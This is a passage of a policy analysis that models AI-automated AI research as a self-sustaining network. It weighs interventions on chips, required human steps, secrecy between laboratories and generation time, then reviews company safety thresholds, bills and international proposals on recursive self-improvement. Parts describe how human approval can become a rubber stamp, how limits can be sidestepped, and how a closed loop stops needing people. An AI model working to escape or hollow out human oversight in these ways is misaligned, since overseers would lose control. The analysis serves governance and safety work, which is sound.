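If chips and power are supplied from outside, only seven of the eight processes are needed, because the laboratory does not have to obtain them. When AI alone carries out those seven, they form an irreducible set, so removing any one breaks the loop. A laboratory that no longer needed people would therefore be easier to break by removing a process than today's laboratories, where people can take over from AI. It would also be harder to stop by persuading its staff, because it would not need any.

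"Nothing" means that the network could no longer make its own research AI, though existing models would still work. We can account for those models by adding a finished model to the food set, deleting training and running the algorithm again. Five processes then survive with AI alone: planning, writing code, running experiments, making data and putting the model to work. AI agents could keep improving the tools around a frozen model even if nobody could train a new one. The LessWrong post *recursive self improvement is three different things* treats this kind of improvement separately because its speed, visibility and governance consequences differ from those of other kinds.

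A deletion lasts only if the deleted input is hard to replace. A laboratory can buy electricity from many suppliers or generate its own. Advanced chips have fewer sources, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make them. But chips already in data centres would keep working for years after new sales stopped.

Human approval is the easiest part to replace, since a laboratory can swap a reviewer for a line of code that approves everything. Evaluation is harder to replace because someone or something has to tell good models from bad ones.

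### Five kinds of intervention

Deletion is the most extreme intervention. Most proposals would instead ration, delay or attach conditions to something, and their effects depend on which quantity they change.

| What changes | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply | A cap on new chips or power | Slows the work, and stops it if the supply and the existing stock both disappear |
| Required human step | A person must accept each model before anyone uses it | Keeps the network open |
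| Pass-through | Independent tests before a change can enter the next model | Lowers R |
| Transfer between laboratories | Secrecy about training methods | Lowers the rate at which the group's gains multiply |
| Generation time | A minimum wait between models | Slows multiplication without changing R |

Rationing chips does not necessarily stop gains from multiplying. In Burtsev's simplest model, a laboratory with half the chips could still have an R of 1.2, but each round would take longer. A supply that grows by a fixed amount each year is a stronger limit, because gains that multiply eventually need more than it can provide.

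Lowering the pass-through lowers R directly. If the research gain is 1.2 and the hardening is 0.8, R is 1.2 at a pass-through of 0.8 and falls below 1 when the pass-through drops below about 0.67. Stricter testing could do this by rejecting or delaying enough changes, but it would hold back useful changes as well as dangerous ones, and better automatic tests could later restore the pass-through.

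A longer generation time limits how fast the loop can grow. With R at 1.5, lengthening each generation from half a year to a year would raise the shortest possible doubling time from ten months to twenty. A laboratory could get around a minimum wait between generations by putting more improvements into each model.

### Cutting transfer between laboratories

Transfer matters most when no laboratory could multiply gains alone. In the earlier two-laboratory example, each turned a gain of 1 into 0.7 for itself and 0.5 for the other, and the total grew by a factor of 1.2 each round. Suppose that both now pass on only 0.2:

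| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| To B | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The factor falls to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If A starts with a gain of 1 and B with 0, their combined gain is 0.90 after one round, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. It now shrinks each round, even though neither laboratory has become worse at using its own discoveries.

Secrecy by one laboratory alone achieves less. If A passes on only 0.2 while B still passes on 0.5, the factor is 0.7 + √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 1.02, so gains still multiply, though slowly. Getting the factor below 1 is also harder with more laboratories. If five laboratories each return 0.7 to themselves and pass 0.2 to each of the others, the factor is 0.7 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.5. Secrecy cannot bring the factor below 1 if any laboratory has an R above 1 by itself.

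Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Reducing transfer can therefore weaken safeguards that depend on outsiders knowing what happens inside a laboratory. Giving evaluators or a regulator private access avoids some of this conflict, though the public still has to trust them.

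### Stopping a loop and slowing one

Suppose AI has doubled a laboratory's pace from 1 to 2 through a loop of strength 0.5, and someone then removes the AI. If people can still do every task, as in mutual acceleration, the pace returns to 1. If AI was the only possible catalyst for some necessary task, the loop depends on AI and the pace falls to zero.

A laboratory can move from the first case to the second without any change in its models. If it stops hiring people who can write training code, or its staff forget how, people can no longer take over that work from the AI. Switching off the AI would then slow the work more, but the laboratory would also lose more by doing so, which gives it more reason to resist.

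Removing people would probably stop AI R&D today, but it would change nothing in a network that produces its own chips and power. A law can keep people necessary in such a network by requiring a human decision, and the form of the requirement matters. *The Expected Number of Viable Autocatalytic Sets in Chemical Reaction Systems* (Kauffman and Steel, 2020) adds inhibitors to the theory. An inhibitor is an item whose presence blocks a process, however many catalysts that process has. In the paper's industrial example, the production of internal combustion engines led people to stop making steam engines.

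If a model needs a person's approval to proceed, that person is a required catalyst. If the person instead has a right of veto, they are a possible inhibitor. The two rules have the same effect when the reviewer is paying attention, but when nobody is, the work stops under the approval rule and continues under the veto rule.

Approval still fails if the reviewer does not understand the decision. Suppose reviewers can properly read 100 code changes a week and AI starts producing 800. If the laboratory enforces careful review, 700 changes join the queue every week and the work slows to the reviewers' pace. If reviewers approve the extra 700 unread, the laboratory keeps its speed but human approval becomes a formality. Better review tools can ease this trade-off, but reviewers who use AI to summarise or check the changes depend on that AI being right.

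Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its share sale, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both monitoring, which informs people after the fact, and blocking measures, which alone can stop a change before it takes effect. Blocking measures include sandboxes, which confine an AI agent to a restricted part of a computer system.

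### Company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains a threshold for automated R&D. Zinner explains that a company can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to a test of closure. The second is to make two years' normal progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

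The second route is about pace, though its last condition also bears on whether gains multiply. The policy would miss a laboratory where AI could do all the work, but only slowly and at greater expense than people. That laboratory would satisfy neither route, even though it no longer needed its staff. The policy might also apply unnecessarily to a loop of strength 0.5 that doubled the pace and then levelled off with people still essential. The condition about further acceleration should exclude this case, but only if Anthropic can tell in time whether a loop will level off or keep accelerating.

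On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The policy allows a decision based on expectation. This helps because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and a week before the announcement Anthropic had admitted noticing one only afterwards, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts.

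Meeting the threshold does not stop anything. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, strengthen security and test its models' alignment. These plans mainly keep human overseers informed. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

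An outside review can correct a company's judgement of whether its models have crossed its own threshold. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that models available by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

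METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers. A laboratory that trains a model in three months could produce another in that time, and a review of the old models would miss it. A review can also raise a needless alarm when an estimate falls close to a sharp threshold. METR's estimate of 1.97 from one indicator is almost exactly at the threshold.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

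A collection of specialised systems could together replace OpenAI's researchers without reaching its "Critical" level, if none was a superhuman scientist and progress was only four times as fast. Drexler described this kind of automation. An excellent coding assistant could trigger the "High" level unnecessarily at a laboratory where a shortage of chips was delaying experiments, so that faster coding barely improved the next model.

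The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for automation and acceleration. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully do the work of any team of Google researchers improving AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In October 2026, FutureSearch gave a roughly 31% chance that Google would report reaching one of them by the end of 2027.

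This division helps separate closure from speed, but Google DeepMind measures only its own models and progress, so it could miss gains that multiply between laboratories when each laboratory's own loop is below 1. A single jump in progress, such as one from a new training method that AI helped to find, could also reach the acceleration level even if no further gains followed.

### Bills and international proposals

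Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In this report's terms, it would mainly delete processes such as training.

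An American law would not cover the same work in a country that did not adopt it, even if the laboratory there had learned from American research. The ban on precursors could apply to a model that has a listed trait but contributes nothing to AI R&D. Reason makes a broader version of that complaint in its headline.

In November, Casar proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban is aimed at the loop, but its reach would depend on how Congress defined that term. A broad definition would cover a student who asks a chatbot to fix a training script, while one that required full autonomy would exclude a laboratory where AI does everything except start each training run. Congress could avoid both errors by asking which human contributions the work would still need if no rule required them.

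The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the US government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A limit on pace could miss a laboratory that no longer needed people but improved at the permitted speed. It could also needlessly restrict a small company catching up with its rivals by copying published methods. Whether a company exceeded the limit would also depend on the scale regulators used to measure capabilities.

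Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the time horizon of AI agents kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold while regulators prepared. The evaluators might be more useful than the limit, because they could check whether human decisions inside the company still had any effect.

The British government has so far proposed the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree to this on 30 November. He wants an international agreement that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The proposal is closest to a required human step. It could fail to cover a laboratory where people approve every model while gains multiply faster than they can follow. Read strictly, it could also cover a program that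 tunes a small model overnight without supervision, even though the program poses little danger and someone can switch it off in the morning.

The Institute for Security and Technology is working on more specific criteria. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* starts from a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

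Asking about configurations is promising because the danger may depend on how several systems fit together. But the institute's definition focuses on one system that changes itself, so it could miss a group of fixed systems that improve one another, or a loop between AI and chip design. It could also needlessly include an agent that rewrites its own prompts several times and then runs out of improvements.

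The proposal closest to the deletion analysis comes from an essay that 虎嗅网 carried in July 2026. Its writer objects that OpenAI and Anthropic regulate by capability and catastrophic risk without breaking up the loop. The essay suggests four gates. The first limits an AI's authority to alter itself or do original research, and the second controls its access to important resources. The third separates the stages of development so that no single system both makes and judges a change, and the fourth requires people to approve major changes before deployment.

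The essay also sets out five levels of regulation. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits, while automatic optimisation toward a fixed target needs isolation and stored records. The strictest level forbids developing full recursive self-improvement without supervision. Separating the stages would remove some of the ways a system could approve its own mistakes. It would not make the network open, because two AI systems that check each other's work don't need people any more than one system does. The rules for automatic optimisation could burden a small team that only wants a program to choose the settings for an image classifier.

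### Acting before or after closure

The case for acting early is that people still have several ways to intervene. As long as AI R&D needs human staff, those staff can refuse to continue, and a government can regulate their work. Once the network is closed on chips and power, their refusal makes no difference, and control depends on restricting those supplies and access to the machines, and on rules that the machines or their owners might evade. A network closed on raw materials alone would not need anyone to sell it chips.

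Results from chemistry give some support to this argument. Steel and colleagues prove that in Kauffman's model, small closed sets are unlikely when catalysts are just common enough for closed sets to appear at all. The first closed sets are therefore large, and removing a single part may be enough to break one. Substitutes can make a network much harder to break. Kauffman and Steel describe a laboratory network of seven RNA reactions in which more than half of the 128 possible subsets are closed. Although AI R&D is not a random chemical network, it also becomes harder to stop as more systems learn to do each task.

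Acting early can hinder ordinary work. A rule that applied whenever AI helped to improve AI would cover coding assistants, automatic tests and much academic research. It would also slow safety work, such as Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one. If R is still below 1, such a rule gives up useful progress to prevent a process that would have slowed down anyway. But waiting for proof is risky, because R can pass 1 long before benchmark scores show it.

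Rivals can also make an early limit less effective. The essay on 虎嗅网 notes that no leading AI company had voluntarily slowed its development because of warnings about risk. Conitzer treats the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. If two companies each score 3 when both wait and 1 when both start, and a company that waits while the other starts scores 0, the result depends on what a company scores by starting alone.

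If starting alone scores 4, each company does better by starting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both wait. An outside authority would have to change the rewards to get them to wait. If starting alone scores only 2, perhaps because an accident would also harm the company that started, each does best by copying the other, so both would wait if each were sure the other was waiting. Disagreements about early limits are often about which of these games the companies are playing.

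In the second game, the companies need a way to check each other. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI R&D the AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify the figures. It says it expects its own numbers would change if developers coordinated to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged.

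Limits on chips and power are much easier to check than limits on pass-through or rules requiring human decisions. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips and measure power use. A rival cannot see from outside whether an engineer read a code change before approving it, or whether a laboratory has quietly passed a training method to a partner, so checking these would require inspectors inside the laboratories. An agreement between companies that distrust each other could therefore begin with chips and power, even though limiting them leaves R unchanged in the simplest model.
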